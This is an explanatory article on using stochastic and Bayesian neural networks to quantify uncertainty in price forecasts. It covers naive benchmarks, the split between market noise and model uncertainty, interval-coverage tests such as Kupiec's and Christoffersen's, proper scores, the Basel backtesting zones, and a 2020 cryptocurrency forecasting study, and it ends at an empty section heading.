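# Stochastic and Bayesian neural networks for quantifying uncertainty in price forecasts

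## Price forecasts and the uncertainty they carry

A price forecast estimates what an asset, such as a share, a currency or a megawatt-hour of electricity, will cost at a later date. Most neural networks for this task return one number, called a point forecast. A stochastic or Bayesian neural network returns a probability distribution over many possible prices. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, points out that financial risk management depends on the tails of that distribution, the rare large losses and gains, rather than on the expected outcome.

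### Returns and volatility

Prices of different assets sit on different scales, so analysts mostly work with returns. The return over a day is the proportional change in the price:

return = (today's price − yesterday's price) / yesterday's price

A share that goes from $200 to $203 has a return of 1.5%. Volatility is the typical size of returns, usually measured by their standard deviation.

In 2001 Rama Cont compiled eleven "stylized facts", statistical regularities in returns across many markets. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) checked all eleven against trades in the 30 stocks of the Dow Jones index between October 2018 and March 2019. It found clear support for eight and none for the other three.

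The first item on Cont's list is that beyond a horizon of about twenty minutes, successive returns are close to uncorrelated, so a rise yesterday is almost no help in predicting whether the price will rise today. The sizes of price moves, however, are correlated over time. Benoit Mandelbrot observed in 1963 that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes – of either sign", a line quoted in *Econophysics* (2009). This pattern, called volatility clustering, fades slowly. Cont estimated that the correlation between absolute returns decays roughly as a power law with an exponent between 0.2 and 0.4. With an exponent of 0.3, the correlation a hundred steps apart is still about a quarter of its value one step apart.

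A model of daily prices therefore has very little information for placing the centre of a forecast, but a good deal for setting its width. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) likewise concludes from Cont's list that the mean is nearly unforecastable and that the changing variance should be modelled rather than treated as a nuisance to correct for.

Returns also have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are far more common than under a normal distribution (the bell curve). Tail fatness is usually measured by excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and typically between 3 and 10 for daily returns, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance*. A daily move of more than four standard deviations would occur about once in 63 years of trading under a normal distribution, but about once every 13 months under a Student-t distribution with an excess kurtosis of 6. Clustering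 explains only part of this, since some of the fatness remains even after adjusting for clustering with a GARCH model, the standard statistical model in which today's variance depends on recent squared returns and recent variance.

### Tomorrow equals today

If returns have no pattern that a forecaster can exploit, the price roughly follows a random walk, in which each day's price is the previous day's plus an unpredictable shock. The best possible point forecast for such a series is the last known price. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) counts stock prices among the series that come close to a random walk, and treats comparison with this "naïve" forecast as necessary for judging a more complex model meaningfully.

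This benchmark is surprisingly hard to beat. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) trained linear regressions and two families of neural network on the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, using data from 2006 to about September 2021. They then forecast the next day's close for each of the 966 days until July 2025. Their main measure of error was the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared miss, in index points. The network figures are averages over 30 training runs.

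| Forecast | RMSE | Correlation with the actual index |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow equals today | 53.16 | 0.9973 |
| Best linear regression | 54.63 | 0.9971 |
| Best LSTM | 54.06 | 0.9972 |
| Best network of any kind | 53.97 | 0.9972 |

No model beat the naive forecast. Averaging ten networks at a time reduced the error to 53.90 and 53.71, still higher than the naive forecast's. A significance test found no significant difference between these averages and the naive forecast, which Sitaula and Opitz attribute to a lack of statistical power rather than equal skill.

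A forecast can have a correlation of 0.997 with the real index, and match it closely on a plot, without predicting its daily changes. Both results come from the level of the index, which climbed from about 4,500 to over 6,000 points during the test. A typical day moved it by only about 1%, so any forecast that stays near yesterday's close will track it closely. The naive forecast predicts that tomorrow's price will equal today's, so its RMSE is just the typical daily price change. This measures the market's volatility, and it would fall in a calm year even if forecasts were no better. Restating forecasts as returns makes this problem clear, because the naive forecast becomes 0% every day.

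*High-performance stock index trading* (2019) reports that an earlier published model was less accurate than the naive forecast, with an average error of 1.08% against 0.83% over the same test period. The naive forecast is still useless to a trader because it predicts no change in price, so it never gives a reason to buy or sell.

Evaluation practices can make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Some researchers smooth the test prices before measuring the error, leave out the naive benchmark, or report only their best training run. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that these practices together can turn an RMSE of about 55 into a reported 34. Luck alone can make a network appear to beat the benchmark, as the best of their 180 runs of the simplest recurrent networks did with an RMSE of 52.99. They tested only one index with one set of nine inputs, so their results don't rule out a network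 that does better. The results do show that a low RMSE on price levels is weak evidence of forecasting skill unless it is compared with the benchmark.

### What a network computes

A neural network turns inputs, here recent prices and indicators, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The results, called activations, feed the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the known answers in past data, usually by reducing the average squared error. After training, each weight has a single value, so the network gives one forecast for each set of inputs.

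An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one day at a time and carries a memory, the cell state c, from each day to the next:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × c̃ₜ

Here c̃ₜ is new candidate content that the network computes from today's input and its previous output. The forget gate fₜ and the input gate iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory stays and how much new content enters. An output gate sets how much of the memory reaches the forecast. Simpler recurrent networks multiply by the same weights at every step, which tends to make the training signal from distant days vanish or explode. The LSTM eases this problem by using addition to update its memory.

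### Distributions and intervals

The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all possible values of the next price or return. A prediction interval summarizes this distribution as a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. A 95% interval usually runs from the value with 2.5% of the probability below it to the value with 2.5% above it. The next section covers tests, against observed prices or returns, of whether 95% of outcomes fall inside the interval.

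Even a naive forecast can have a prediction interval. According to the textbook section *Prediction intervals*, the standard deviation of a one-step forecast is almost the same as that of the model's residuals (its errors on the data used to fit it), and exactly the same for the naive method, which has no parameters to estimate. With an RMSE of 53.16 and normally distributed errors, the 95% interval is today's close plus or minus 104 points. This interval is easy to compute, but its width is the same in calm markets and in crashes. Because volatility clusters, a better model could adjust the width to market conditions.

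A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, which describes uncertainty about a fixed unknown quantity such as the average return. The blog post *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of forecast error: random variation in individual outcomes, imprecise parameter estimates, doubt about settings such as how many past days to include, doubt about whether the model suited past data, and doubt about whether it will still suit future data. A prediction interval should cover all five, while a confidence interval covers only the imprecise parameter estimates.

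### Weights as random quantities

Many different sets of weights can fit the same price history about equally well, and ordinary training keeps one and discards the rest. The Bayesian alternative keeps them all and gives each a probability. It starts from a prior, p(w), a distribution over the weights w before any data come in. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that the data D would have had if w were the right weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the updated distribution over the weights:

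p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

To forecast an outcome y from an input x, the method averages the forecasts of all possible weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, a computer draws a few dozen or a few hundred sets of weights from the posterior and runs the network once with each. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) gives the intuition that uncertainty is low where the sampled networks agree and high where they disagree. The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator, p(D), is a sum over every possible setting of what may be thousands or millions of weights. No computer can carry out that sum exactly, so each Bayesian case later on relies on some approximation.

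Jospin and colleagues also distinguish stochastic networks from Bayesian ones. A network is stochastic if it has random weights or activations, so that its output varies from run to run. It is Bayesian if it is also trained with Bayesian inference, so that the randomness comes from a posterior. The distinction matters in practice because someone can make a network stochastic by adding noise to its activations and choosing the amount by hand. Its forecasts will then vary, but the data may not have influenced how much.

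### Market noise and model uncertainty

Price forecasts are uncertain for two reasons. The first is market noise (aleatoric uncertainty), which would remain even with the best possible model. The second is model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty), which is doubt about which weights are right. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) distinguishes the two by the effect of more data, which reduces model uncertainty but not the noise.

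Suppose that a computer draws N sets of weights, and that the network with the i-th set predicts a mean return μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) gives the total variance of the forecast as

total variance = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + [ (1/N) Σ μᵢ² − ((1/N) Σ μᵢ)² ]

The first term is the mean of the predicted variances, which is the market noise. The bracket is the variance of the predicted means, which is the model uncertainty. The formula follows from the definition of variance. The expected squared return under draw i is σᵢ² + μᵢ², and averaging this over the draws and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the two terms. For example, three draws with means of −0.1%, 0% and 0.1% and standard deviations of 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2% give a noise term of 1.027 and a model uncertainty of 0.007 in squared percentage points, for an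 overall standard deviation of about 1.02%.

That lopsidedness is normal for daily returns, and ignoring it makes an interval badly wrong. In the simplest model, the only unknown is a share's mean daily return. If an analyst has 250 daily returns, about a year's worth, with a standard deviation of 1%, the standard error of their mean is 1% / √250, or about 0.063%. With a flat prior, the posterior for the mean is normal, with that standard deviation, and 95% of it lies within 0.124 percentage points of the sample mean.

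That band is correct for the mean but far too narrow as a forecast of tomorrow's return, which will scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 1%. If returns are normal, only about 10% of outcomes will fall inside the "95%" band. The correct interval adds the two variances, 1² + 0.063² = 1.004, and extends 1.96 percentage points either side, about sixteen times as far. More data make the mistake worse. With 1,000 returns, the band shrinks to 0.062 points either side and contains about 5% of outcomes.

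This error is much easier to make with a neural network than with a one-parameter model, because the scatter of repeated runs looks like a complete forecast distribution. Jospin and colleagues include a noise term in their model, but their covariance formula for summarising the draws measures only how much the networks' outputs differ from one another. For dropout, which switches off random units on each run, Besher and colleagues state that the draws approximate the predictive distribution only when combined with an output likelihood that accounts for observation noise.

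Leaving out the noise term does less damage when the series is more predictable. *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber* (Zhu and Laptev, 2017) forecast daily trip numbers in eight North American cities and checked how often its 95% intervals contained the outcome. Coverage was 78% with dropout only in the forecasting part of the network and 91% when dropout was extended to the encoder, which condenses recent history. Adding the noise term raised average coverage to 95%, with 90% in Chicago and 99% in Boston. Trip numbers follow calendar patterns, and the network's average percentage error was less than half that of a "same as yesterday" forecast. Noise is therefore a smaller part of the total uncertainty than it is for daily returns, and leaving it out did less damage.

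Zhu and Laptev estimated a single noise level from errors on held-out data. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025), which derives the same split of the variance, also held the noise constant in its experiments, so only disagreement between draws could widen an interval from one input to another. Constant noise is a poor fit for prices because volatility clusters. The noise changes from week to week, so σᵢ has to change with the recent data. The formula also doesn't cover the last item on the blog post's list, a model that stops being right. Zhu and Laptev acknowledge that their version holds only if new observations arise by the same process as the old ones, which may not be the case in a market crash.

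## How interval coverage is tested

### Counting misses

The simplest way to check 95% intervals is to count the outcomes that fall inside them. Their share of all outcomes is the empirical coverage, which should be close to the nominal coverage, the 95% probability that the forecaster stated in advance. The count is meaningful only if each interval was set before its outcome was known and the model was not trained on the test days.

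Empirical coverage has sampling error. If prices fall outside their intervals independently, each with probability p, the standard error of coverage over n forecasts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a 95% interval and 250 forecasts, about a year of trading days, this is 1.4 percentage points, so a calibrated interval can easily show coverage of 93% or 97%. With 100 forecasts, the standard error is 2.2 points. Reducing it to half a point takes 1,900 forecasts, more than seven years of daily data.

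Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave the standard test of the count. It compares two probabilities of the observed record of hits and misses. One assumes that the true miss rate is the stated rate p, and the other assumes that it is the observed rate x/n, where x is the number of misses:

LR = −2 ln { [(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ pˣ] / [(1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ (x/n)ˣ] }

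The statistic is zero when the two rates agree and grows as they diverge. If the interval has the correct coverage, the statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of samples.

Suppose a 95% interval misses 20 times in 250 forecasts. The observed miss rate is 8%, and

LR = 2 × [20 ln(0.08/0.05) + 230 ln(0.92/0.95)] = 2 × (9.40 − 7.38) = 4.04

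The test narrowly rejects the interval; with 19 misses, the statistic would be 3.09 and the interval would pass. The test also rejects intervals that miss too rarely. With 250 forecasts, an interval passes if it misses 7 to 19 times, which is an observed coverage of 92.4% to 97.2%. An interval with a true coverage of 92% would fail only about half the time, so a pass on one year of data is weak evidence that the coverage is correct.

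### Misses that cluster

Kupiec's formula uses the number of misses but not their dates, so twenty misses spread over a year and twenty in a single month both give a statistic of 4.04. This is a serious gap for price forecasts because volatility clusters, and an interval that widens too slowly will miss several times in a row. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only the overall miss rate and assumed constant variance even where that was clearly wrong.

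His independence test checks whether a miss today changes the chance of a miss tomorrow. Take the same 20 misses in 250 forecasts, and suppose that 10 of them directly follow another miss. If the first and last days are not misses, the 249 pairs of successive days divide up like this:

| | No miss the next day | Miss the next day |
|---|---|---|
| After a day without a miss | 219 | 10 |
| After a miss | 10 | 10 |

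The miss rate is 10/229, or 4.4%, after an ordinary day and 10/20, or 50%, after a miss. The test compares the likelihood of the record under these two separate rates with its likelihood under a single rate of 20/249:

- Two rates: 219 ln(219/229) + 10 ln(10/229) + 10 ln(0.5) + 10 ln(0.5) = −54.95
- One rate: 229 ln(229/249) + 20 ln(20/249) = −69.61

Twice the difference is 29.3, and the critical value is again 3.84. The clustering is therefore much clearer evidence of failure than the number of misses, whose statistic barely exceeded the critical value. If only 2 of the 20 misses had followed another miss, about as many as expected by chance, the statistic would have been 0.1. An interval can also have almost exactly the expected number of misses and still fail badly. With 12 misses, 6 of them directly after another, Kupiec's statistic is 0.02 and Christoffersen's is 23.6.

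The joint test of coverage and independence adds the two statistics and compares the sum with 5.99, the 5% critical value for two degrees of freedom. Here the sum is about 33.4, so the interval fails. Adding the statistics can hide a failure, however. Twenty scattered misses give 4.04 + 0.11 = 4.15, so an interval that fails the count test passes the joint test. It is safer to report both statistics.

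Christoffersen's test checks only for dependence between consecutive days, so it can fail to detect the looser clustering that is usual in markets. Suppose half the days in a year are calm, with a standard deviation of returns of 0.5%, and half are turbulent, with 1.5%. A fixed interval of plus or minus 2.47 percentage points contains 95% of normally distributed returns overall, but almost 100% on calm days and 90% on turbulent ones. A typical year would have 12 misses, all on turbulent days, with perhaps one directly after another. Kupiec's statistic is then 0.02 and Christoffersen's is 0.3, so the interval passes both tests. Comparing the miss rates on calm and turbulent days gives a likelihood ratio of 17.2, a decisive rejection.

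Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli's dynamic quantile test (2004) makes this kind of comparison with a regression. If an interval is right, nothing known beforehand should help predict a miss. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, use a logistic version, in which π is the probability of a miss:

ln(π / (1 − π)) = a + b₁ × (1 if the previous day was a miss, otherwise 0) + b₂ × V

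V can be any quantity available when the forecast was made, such as a recent forecast of risk. The test rejects the interval if b₁ or b₂ differs significantly from zero, or if the constant a implies a miss rate other than the stated one. Its power depends on the choice of V. In the calm-and-turbulent example, a measure of recent volatility would reveal that the fixed interval is flawed, but yesterday's interval width would not, because the width never changes.

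Berkowitz and colleagues compared these tests on value-at-risk, the lower end of a one-sided interval, which marks a loss that a bank should exceed on only a small stated share of days, usually 1%. They simulated profits and losses from GARCH models fitted to four trading desks of a large international bank. They then estimated each day's value-at-risk as a quantile of the previous 250 days' simulated results, the usual method at banks. These forecasts had roughly the right average miss rate but responded too slowly to changes in volatility. For the 1% value-at-risk, the Engle-Manganelli test detected this flaw most often at every sample size. Kupiec's test did poorly, as Berkowitz and colleagues expected, because it cannot detect errors in timing. For the 5% value-at-risk, a test based on the number of days between misses sometimes did better than the Engle-Manganelli test.

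On the bank's real forecasts, at least one test rejected the model at the 10% level for three of the four desks. One desk's forecasts were too cautious. They missed once in more than 600 days, while a correct model would have missed about six times.

All of these tests are unreliable when misses are rare. A correct 1% value-at-risk has only two or three misses a year, and Berkowitz and colleagues found that the standard critical values can then be highly misleading. They instead simulated thousands of sequences of independent misses at the stated rate and counted how often the statistic was at least as large as the one observed. Intraday data raise another problem. *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data* (Clements and Taylor, 2003) used futures on the FTSE 100, the main index of large British companies, to show that Christoffersen's original test is unsuitable when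 volatility has a regular periodic pattern.

### Testing the whole distribution

A network that outputs a full predictive distribution implies an interval at every level, and its 95% interval may be right while its 50% interval is wrong. The probability integral transform tests all levels at once. It replaces each outcome y by

z = F(y)

where F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome of y or lower. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 0% and standard deviation 1%, a return of −1% gives z = 0.16. When the forecasts are right, z is below 0.1 on 10% of days, below 0.2 on 20%, and so on, so its values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A miss of the central 95% interval is simply a z below 0.025 or above 0.975.

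Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, proved that correct one-step forecasts also make the z values independent. They recommend plotting a histogram of z, along with the autocorrelations of z and of the squares and higher powers of its deviations from the mean. The histogram should be flat. It has peaks at both ends if the forecasts are too narrow and a hump in the middle if they are too wide. The autocorrelations should be near zero. Autocorrelation in the squares means the forecasts have not captured changes in volatility.

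The first test used 8,000 simulated returns from a GARCH model with fat tails. One forecast applied the overall distribution of the first 4,000 returns, unchanged, to each of the next 4,000 days. A histogram of the percentiles at which the later returns fell in this distribution was almost perfectly flat, but the squared deviations of those percentiles from their mean were strongly autocorrelated. A forecast's intervals can therefore have the correct average coverage at every level without showing which days are riskier.

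They then fitted models to daily S&P 500 returns from 1962–1978 and tested them on 4,298 days from 1979 to 1995. A fixed normal distribution failed on both the histogram and the autocorrelation plot. A GARCH model with normally distributed shocks removed the autocorrelation, but slightly too many outcomes still fell in the middle and tails of its forecast distributions. Replacing the normal distribution with a fat-tailed Student-t improved the histogram a little.

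The method also applies to Bayesian forecasts. Diebold and colleagues reject the objection that there is nothing to test because a Bayesian predictive distribution follows from the prior, the likelihood and the data. They answer that a wrong likelihood gives poor forecasts whether or not the forecaster is Bayesian. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, point out that 90% intervals from Bayesian networks often don't contain 90% of outcomes, because the model is wrong or the inference is approximate.

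Kuleshov and colleagues plot the same information as a calibration curve. For each of several levels p, the curve shows the share of days with z ≤ p, which are the days when the outcome fell below the forecast's p-quantile. A calibrated forecast gives a diagonal line. If a network's predicted standard deviation is half the true one and returns are normal, 20.5% of outcomes fall below its 5% quantile and 79.5% below its 95% quantile, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. The network's 95% interval contains only 67% of outcomes.

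To get a single number, Kuleshov and colleagues add up the squared gaps between the curve and the diagonal. They calculated this calibration error for several methods on eight small datasets, one of them called "stocks". On that dataset, Bayesian linear regression had the smallest average percentage error, 0.5%, but a calibration error of 0.163. A network with concrete dropout, a form of dropout that learns how often to switch units off, had a larger percentage error of 1.1% but a calibration error of only 0.039. The closest point forecasts therefore didn't come with the most reliable probabilities. They chose the test cases at random rather than taking the latest ones, however, so this was not a test of forecasting the future. (They also propose a way to rescale the stated probabilities, which the later section on the VIX takes up.)

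Shuffling the days leaves a calibration curve unchanged, so like Kupiec's count, it can't show whether misses cluster in time. Checking for clustering also requires the autocorrelation plots.

### Proper scores

The tests so far can reject a forecast, but they are a poor way to choose between two forecasts that pass. For intervals the usual measure is the interval score, which Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, define for an interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α:

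score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

A lower score is better. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, and each percentage point by which the return falls outside the interval adds 40 to the score. An interval from −2% to 2% scores 4 if it contains the return, and 4 + 40 = 44 if the return is −3%.

The factor 2/α makes the true quantiles the best choice. Moving the upper end outward by a tiny amount d always costs d in width. It saves 40d whenever the outcome lies above the interval. If that happens with probability 2.5%, the expected saving is 40 × 0.025 × d = d, which exactly offsets the cost. If it happens more often, widening the interval pays, and if less often, narrowing it does. For normal returns with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, the expected scores are:

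| Interval (percentage points) | Coverage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| ±1.50 | 86.6% | 5.34 |
| ±1.96 | 95.0% | 4.68 |
| ±2.50 | 98.8% | 5.16 |

The score can also distinguish between forecasts with the same coverage. In the calm-and-turbulent example, a fixed interval of ±2.47 points and an interval that widens and narrows with the true standard deviation both contain 95% of outcomes. The fixed interval has an expected score of 6.19, compared with 4.68 for the varying one.

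A score with this property is called proper. Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery gave the standard account in 2007. Under a proper score, forecasters cannot improve the score they expect by stating anything other than what they believe. The simplest case is a yes-or-no event with a squared penalty. Suppose a forecaster believes that a price will rise with probability 0.7 but states q. The expected penalty is

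0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

The expected penalty is lowest at q = 0.7, where it is 0.21, compared with 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.30 at q = 1. Without the squares, it would be 0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, which is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster would do best by pretending to be certain.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the squared penalty to a whole distribution. Every threshold x defines a yes-or-no event, namely whether the outcome is at or below x, and the forecast gives it the probability F(x). The score adds up the squared penalties over all thresholds:

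CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the outcome y is at or below x and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster believes the probability that y ≤ x is G(x), the expected penalty at x is (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)). Only the first term depends on the stated forecast F(x), and it is zero when F(x) = G(x). Reporting G therefore minimizes the expected penalty at every threshold, and so minimizes the expected score as a whole.

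An equivalent formula is more convenient for a stochastic network:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The CRPS is the average distance between the draws and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of draws. If every draw is the same, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error. It can therefore compare a point forecast with a full distribution on the same scale, which neither RMSE nor coverage can do.

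Proper scores don't settle every comparison. The true distribution is at least as good as any other for every user, but Diebold and colleagues showed that no ranking of two wrong distributions can suit all users. An investor who needs only the expected return may be better served by a forecast with the right centre but too much spread, while the same forecast may be the worse choice for an options trader, because option prices depend on volatility.

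### The Basel rule for banks

The coverage test with the most money riding on it is a simple count. Banks that use their own models to calculate capital for trading losses must compare their daily 99% value-at-risk with what they actually gained or lost. Under the rule published by the BIS, the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, the number of exceptions (misses) in 250 observations determines a capital multiplier:

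| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

Older descriptions give multipliers from 3 to 4, which come from the previous version of the rule. These figures can still apply in some countries because national regulators adopt the Basel standards at different times.

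The zones balance the risk of rejecting a correct model against the risk of accepting an inaccurate one. A correct 99% model averages 2.5 exceptions a year, but in about 11% of years it will have five or more and leave the green zone. A model with a true coverage of only 97% averages three times as many exceptions, but in about 13% of years it will have four or fewer and stay in the green zone. If the threshold for rejection were raised to seven exceptions, nearly all correct models would pass. The 97% model would also pass 37.5% of the time, according to SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the Basel guidance. The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single threshold keeps both errors low.

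A bank's zone does not depend on when its exceptions occur. Four exceptions in one week of a crash leave a bank in the green zone, although they are much stronger evidence against its model than four spread over the year. Berkowitz and colleagues argued in 2009 that regulators would do better with a test like Engle and Manganelli's.

### What a pass does not prove

Passing the count test, which checks how often returns fall inside the interval, is no evidence that a network has learned anything about how risk changes. A fixed interval from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of past returns can pass without any forecasting model, because it will contain about 95% of future returns as long as the long-run distribution stays the same.

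Overall coverage also doesn't separate misses below the interval from misses above it, as *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (Cuonzo and Deliu, 2026) points out. An interval with 12 misses in 250 days passes Kupiec's test even if all 12 are below the interval. If both ends were correctly placed, all the misses would fall on the same side in about one in 2,000 samples with 12 misses. An investor who cares mainly about losses should test the lower end separately.

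A forecaster can pass even the independence test without knowing anything about prices. Suppose that each day a computer chooses at random, issuing an interval from −100% to +100% with 95% probability and one from 50% to 51% otherwise. Practically every daily return of a stock index falls inside the first interval and outside the second, so misses occur at random on about 5% of days and the intervals tend to pass the tests of Kupiec and Christoffersen. A dynamic quantile test detects the problem if it includes the day's own interval as a predictor, because which interval is issued almost completely determines whether it will miss. The interval score also penalizes these forecasts, since their width alone adds about 190 percentage points to the average score.

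Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster of yes-or-no events, such as whether a price will rise, can be calibrated in the long run without any knowledge of the process, provided the forecaster may randomize. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent picks to spoil the forecasts. In a simple version of the method, the forecaster uses a grid of probabilities, such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and records how often the event followed each forecast. If no probability has an accurate record, then for some neighbouring pair the event has occurred too often for the lower probability and too rarely for the higher. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, with odds chosen so that the effects on the two records roughly cancel whether or not the event occurs. The opponent can see the records but not the next random draw, so they cannot make the errors keep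 growing.

This method produces its forecasts entirely by bookkeeping, so good calibration over a long period does not show that a forecaster understands the market. Demonstrating skill also requires evidence of sharpness, such as a better interval score or CRPS than a simple benchmark.

Recent work has tried to measure calibration case by case rather than on average. Allen and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in October 2026, call an interval auto-calibrated if its ends are the correct quantiles given the interval itself. Among all the days with an interval from −1% to 1%, for example, 2.5% of returns should fall below −1% and 2.5% above 1%, and the same should hold for every other interval that the model issues. They split the average interval score into three parts:

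average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of the best constant interval. Discrimination is how much the forecasts improve on that score after recalibration. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score because they were not calibrated in this stricter sense.

One test used 90% intervals for the number of comments on 8,190 Facebook posts. Intervals from a neural network with a conformal correction, which sets the width from past errors, contained 90% of outcomes and had an average width of 1.11. Intervals from a similar network without the correction contained 89% and had an average width of 1.57. The corrected network had a worse interval score, 6.17 against 4.34, even though the common practice of preferring the narrowest intervals with correct coverage would favor it. Narrower intervals are reliably better only if the intervals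 are calibrated case by case.

A drawback of the method is that it usually cannot order two intervals for daily returns. Allen and colleagues estimate the correct quantiles by assuming that higher intervals go with higher outcomes, and one interval counts as higher only if both its ends are at least as high as the other's. Intervals for daily returns mostly share a centre near zero and differ in width, so one usually lies inside the other. Most of the information in these forecasts is in the width, so they can still be informative, although Allen and colleagues argue that forecasts without such an order are clearly uninformative. They recommend at least 500 forecasts, or about two years of trading days.

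Grouping the days by interval width or recent volatility and calculating coverage in each group is a cruder check, but it works better here. Han and Lin (2026), in *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage*, found intervals that contained 90% of outcomes overall but only about 76% on the most volatile days. Such checks need long test periods because splitting the forecasts makes each coverage estimate less precise. With 250 forecasts, the standard error of a 95% interval's coverage is 1.4 percentage points for the full sample and 3.1 for each of five equal groups.

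## Random activations: a cryptocurrency study of 2020

The simplest way to make a network stochastic is to train it normally and then randomly perturb its activations each time it runs. Patel Jay, Vasu Kalariya and colleagues used this method to forecast the prices of Bitcoin, Ethereum and Litecoin in their 2020 paper *Stochastic Neural Networks for Cryptocurrency Price Prediction*. Their network is not Bayesian because it has no prior or posterior.

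### The layer rule

On each day t, a neuron first computes its ordinary activation hₜ. The network then replaces it with

sₜ = hₜ + γ ξₜ (hₜ − sₜ₋₁)

Here sₜ₋₁ is the same neuron's disturbed activation from the day before, so the bracket is roughly the latest change in what the neuron responds to. Jay and colleagues treat this change as the market's reaction. The random number ξₜ is drawn afresh each time, and the perturbation factor γ sets the strength of the noise. When γ = 0, the network is an ordinary one. The next layer receives sₜ instead of hₜ and applies the same rule to its own neurons.

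Take one neuron with sₜ₋₁ = 0.40 and γ = 0.5, and let ξ be uniform between 0 and 1. If today's ordinary activation is 0.50, a draw of ξ = 0.2 gives 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.51, and a draw of 0.8 gives 0.54. Other values of hₜ give these results:

| Ordinary activation hₜ | Change from 0.40 | Range of sₜ | Average sₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 0.41 | +0.01 | 0.410 to 0.415 | 0.4125 |
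| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 only | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.275 |

The noise grows with the size of the latest move, which makes sense in a market where volatility clusters. But it depends very little on earlier moves, so one quiet day in the middle of a crash shrinks it to nearly nothing, whereas a GARCH model would still forecast high variance from the days before.

The random walk motivates the rule. A follow-up by most of the same team, *Stochastic Neural Networks-Based Algorithmic Trading for the Cryptocurrency Market* (Kalariya, Parmar and colleagues, 2022), describes the rule as "essentially a random walk amplified by the market reaction". The researchers argue that a price would be predictable with complete information, but that forecasters lack much of this information, so a deterministic model is unsuitable.

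In a random walk, however, each shock stays in the price permanently. The network instead recomputes hₜ from fresh data every day, and yesterday's disturbed value enters with a minus sign. If γξ is 0.1, an extra 0.01 in yesterday's activation lowers today's by 0.001, and the effect is even smaller the day after, so the shocks die out within days. If prices do follow a random walk, the best point forecast is the last price. The theory therefore supports reporting a wide distribution, but it doesn't suggest that point forecasts will be more accurate.

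### What the study measured

The data covered about 850 days, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Each day had 23 features, including prices, trading volume, mining difficulty, and the number of transactions, tweets and Google searches. The networks took seven days of features as input and forecast the price on the eighth. Jay and colleagues trained two kinds, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a plain stack of layers) and an LSTM. They added the noise only after training and ran each stochastic model 100 times.

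The stochastic versions' percentage error was lower than that of the deterministic ones, in relative terms, by 1.56% to 1.76% with one way of normalising the data and by 3.91% to 7.41% with the other. The smallest of these improvements would reduce an average error of 4% to about 3.94%, and the largest would reduce it to about 3.70%.

The choice of architecture mattered more. *A Deep Learning Approach to Predict the Fall [of Price] of Cryptocurrency* (2024) quotes the study's RMSE on normalised Bitcoin prices as 0.0565 for the MLP and 0.0812 for the LSTM, 44% higher. The LSTM's error was also 18% to 19% higher for Ethereum and Litecoin.

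### Where the gain may come from

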